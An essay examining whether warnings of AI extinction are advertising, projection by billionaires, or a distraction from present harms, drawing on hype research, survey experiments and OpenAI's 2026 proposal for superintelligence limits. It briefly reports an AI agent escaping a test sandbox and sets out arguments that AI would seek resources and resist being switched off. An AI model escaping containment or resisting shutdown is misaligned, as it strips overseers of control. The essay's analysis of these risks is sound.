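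The suspicion combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that warnings of extinction advertise a product's power. The second is that billionaires fear AI because they see their own conduct in it. The third is that talk of AI extinction distracts people from the harms AI does now.

### Fear as an advertisement

Days after ChatGPT came out, Elon Musk posted a tweet that could be read as either a warning or a compliment: "ChatGPT is scary good. We are not far from dangerously strong AI."

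Jascha Bareis (2026), of the University of Fribourg, used the tweet and other material in *Ask Me Anything* to reconstruct how ChatGPT became a sensation. He studied the period from November 2022 to August 2024. He collected the web pages of six chatbots, including old versions from the Internet Archive, and the posts, blogs and interviews of 17 prominent men, from Bill Gates to Nick Bostrom. He also selected 86 New York Times articles from 866 search results. He read all this closely and labeled recurring metaphors, stories and images.

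Four themes stood out. Companies let people think a chatbot was a store of knowledge, as when ChatGPT's opening page displayed "Ask me anything!" Journalists dwelt on chatbots' uncanny behavior, as when Kevin Roose of the Times published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. The press also portrayed commercial rivalry as a battle, more eagerly than the companies' leaders did. The last theme was apocalypse or salvation, and Bareis places the extinction statement there. He argues that it won chatbots enormous attention and pushed aside questions about who owns the models and the data.

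Bareis argues convincingly that awe and dread fed the same excitement. But close reading can't show which themes in a set of texts brought in users or money, and he acknowledges that he left out investment figures. Neither the first famous open letter about AI risk nor the extinction statement can have caused the initial rush of users, because ChatGPT already had 100 million by February 2023, a month before the letter and three months before the statement. He also defines hype as "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible," so anyone who calls the extinction warning hype has already assumed it is implausible, an assumption that no web page or headline could establish.

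The people with the most AI to sell mostly played down fears about it, when they should have been spreading them if fear sells AI. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and two years later Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release, evidently without the company needing to frighten investors. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook were endangering the world.

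The advertising claim fits OpenAI better. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity," and later that year he co-founded OpenAI with the stated aim of developing AI safely. By November 2023, when the company was a commercial success, he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. He first expressed the fear before he had an AI company to advertise, though a cynic will say that he used it to attract money and talent and dropped it once safety became expensive. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a narrower claim, that companies use the subject to present themselves as the careful ones. That seems plausible for a young AI lab but much less so for Amazon.

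Some critics add that companies talk up extinction to get rules that suit them. In 2024 a California bill concerned mainly with catastrophic harm, SB 1047, would have imposed safety tests and legal liability on the makers of the largest models. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The companies' opposition counts against the idea that they were frightening people to get such a law. It doesn't refute the claim that talk of extinction is advertising, because a company might enjoy the publicity that fear brings and still hate regulation.

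### Interested witnesses

Even if every AI executive who warns of extinction does it for money, their motive would be very weak evidence about whether AI could cause extinction. A warning is evidence of danger only if the speaker would be less likely to give it when there is no danger. If an executive would give the same warning either way, a listener who thought the danger had a 5% chance of being real before hearing it should still think so afterward. To lower her estimate, she would need reason to think that executives warn more often when there is no danger.

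Reassurances about AI risk warrant the same skepticism, because Zuckerberg and Huang also had products to protect. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the tobacco and energy industries typically played down risks.

The case for taking extinction seriously also rests on arguments, and on the testimony of people with less to gain than tech executives. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how this affected the company. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, is a university professor. Bareis lists both alongside the executives. He advises critics to challenge a speaker's right to be heard rather than the plausibility of what he says, because he thinks any debate draws more attention to the claims. This may be good advice about publicity, but a critic who followed it would not find out whether the warning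 was right.

### "A devil in their own image"

Musk once imagined an AI strawberry picker that destroys humanity to maximize its production. In a 2017 BuzzFeed essay, Ted Chiang, the science-fiction writer whose story became the film *Arrival*, asked why so many technologists found this believable. In the passages reprinted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, he answered that they already knew such entities, because a tech start-up also pursues one goal, ignores the consequences and tries to destroy its competitors. He wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image." Chiang argued that both the strawberry picker and the corporation lack insight, by which he meant the ability to recognize one's own condition.

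This psychological explanation accounts for too little. Bezos and Zuckerberg dismissed the danger even though they built two of the most aggressive companies in the world, and Hinton and Bengio came to fear it after careers in research. The case for the danger also doesn't depend on a market. As Swoboda and colleagues outline it, it is hard to tell a machine exactly what one wants, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off. They illustrate this with the ancient Greek story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

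Chiang's comparison between corporations and AI is better than his account of founders' psychology, and closer to Spencer's approach, because it concerns what companies reward. But it supports the fear of AI that Chiang meant to explain away. He grants that people run corporations and presumably have insight, even if capitalism discourages them from using it. Employees can refuse an order, leak a document or go on strike. If organizations full of such people still do great damage in pursuit of a target, a more capable system with no people in it ought to be more worrying.

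### Five headlines about the end of the world

The distraction claim is the easiest of the three to test, at least for individuals. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

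Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the quality of the prose would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

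The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The researchers tested 69 hypotheses, so a few would look significant by chance alone. The values in the last column are corrected for this, and by convention a value under 0.05 counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
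| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

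The headlines made people think AI was more capable of ending the world and, if anything, slightly more capable of doing harm now. In every group, participants considered immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses more likely than existential ones. The second study did find a drop of 0.42 points, as the distraction claim predicts, but it narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger third study. The result is weak, but it counts somewhat against the paper's firm title.

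Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. By contrast, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, takes the study to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true."

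### Whose attention?

According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the experiments weigh against the idea that talk of extinction simply distracts individuals from present harms, but leave open how it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey participant can give ten out of ten to both extinction and job losses, but parliaments have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money.

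There is some evidence of influence at that level. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual speech in September 2023, and Bengio presented his worries to the US Senate twice that year. Distraction would also require other issues to have received less attention as a result.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for such losses and found few. Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes in the same year that he vetoed SB 1047, and Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches and funding, had held steady or grown. But one of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the first open letter, so he also has a stake in the question. Funding for AI ethics may also have grown less after ChatGPT than it would have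 without the talk of extinction, and the paper has no comparison that could rule this out.

They also concede that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for example, might help people whom an algorithm treats unfairly but do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Somebody has to decide how to divide money and staff between the two goals.

Nature's editors wanted to focus on present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial, quotes them contrasting "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "serious discussion about actual risks." The word "actual" implies that existential risks aren't real risks. But every risk concerns something that may not happen, and a biased hiring program and a runaway superintelligence differ in how probable and how bad they are. If the editors thought a runaway superintelligence was too improbable to matter, they should have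 argued that.

### A case for worrying about both

A socialist can take extinction seriously without trusting the executives who warn of it. An AI that could do any job would work without wages or a union, so companies would have an enormous incentive to build it even at some risk to everybody. If it went wrong, they would bear only a small part of the loss, as with pollution. Nobody could count on unplugging it, because by then it might be the most valuable property in the world, and its owners would want to keep it running. On this view, unemployment and extinction have a common cause, since a few companies choose what to build based on profit. If the left dismisses the risk of extinction as marketing, it lets those companies write the rules.

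This argument explains much of why companies race, but changing who owns them may achieve less than it implies. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built biological weapons and let anthrax escape from a military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979.

There is also a tactical reason to link extinction risk to present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), campaigners looking for what works, tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argued that extinction warnings had failed to mobilize the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Concern rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, extinction warnings would also do little to distract the public from present harms.

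In Salon's June 2026 interview *AI doomerism is misplaced*, the novelist and digital-rights activist Cory Doctorow says the left should stop talking about AI extinction. He argues that investors pay much more for a company that is still growing, so one that has saturated its market needs a new story, and the current story is that AI will replace workers. Anyone who calls AI extraordinary, even extraordinarily evil, supports that story, because Altman can in effect tell an investor that even his critics believe he is about to make God. Doctorow would rather call AI a normal technology, mostly a kind of plug-in, and he sees no need for a moratorium. If an army bombs a hospital on a program's advice, he wants the people responsible to face a war crimes tribunal, just as if they had chosen the target themselves.

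He is right about the hospital. Blaming the machine is a convenient way for people to avoid responsibility, and a tribunal that rejected that excuse would do more good than a debate about superintelligence. But a tribunal can only be held after a disaster, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to hold one.

His advice about language has a different problem. Whether AI is normal depends on the technology itself, even if calling it extraordinary helps companies sell it. AI systems have achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which no word-processor plug-in has done. Critics who keep calling AI ordinary when it isn't will also struggle to defend the workers it replaces.

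### OpenAI asks for limits

The picture of tech executives calming the public needs updating. In September 2026, OpenAI was calling for a slower AI race, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI said it also paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment.

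On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show it had enough safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they favored perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the common measure, and thought the first threshold should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They did not give a figure for the first threshold, say who would check compliance, or name a penalty for companies that broke the rules.

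Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read this as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits." The journalist Alex Shultz had already criticized the September appeals in the title of *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down* (2026). Critics who see such warnings as advertising can point out that the public learns OpenAI's product may soon be too clever to release without a treaty, while the company gives up nothing it can't take back. Rules that demand costly safeguards at every step would also suit a firm that can already afford them. In its announcement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI."

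Someone worried about extinction could read the same text as the proposal a frightened company in a race ought to make. A firm that slows down alone loses customers to one that doesn't, and Altman and Brockman say their September pause came "at a real competitive cost." Rules that applied to every firm would remove that disadvantage. The same proposal is to be expected under the socialist account of competition, in which companies are trapped in the race even as they profit from it.

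A sincere company and a cynical one could both have published the proposal, so its wording doesn't show which reading is right. If a government offered to write the limits into law, with a numerical threshold, outside inspectors and fines, a sincere company would support the law, and one that wanted the publicity would probably find a reason to oppose it, as OpenAI did with SB 1047. Neither of the proposal's principles deals with lost jobs, surveillance or biased decisions, but inspectors with real access to a company's models could look for those as well.
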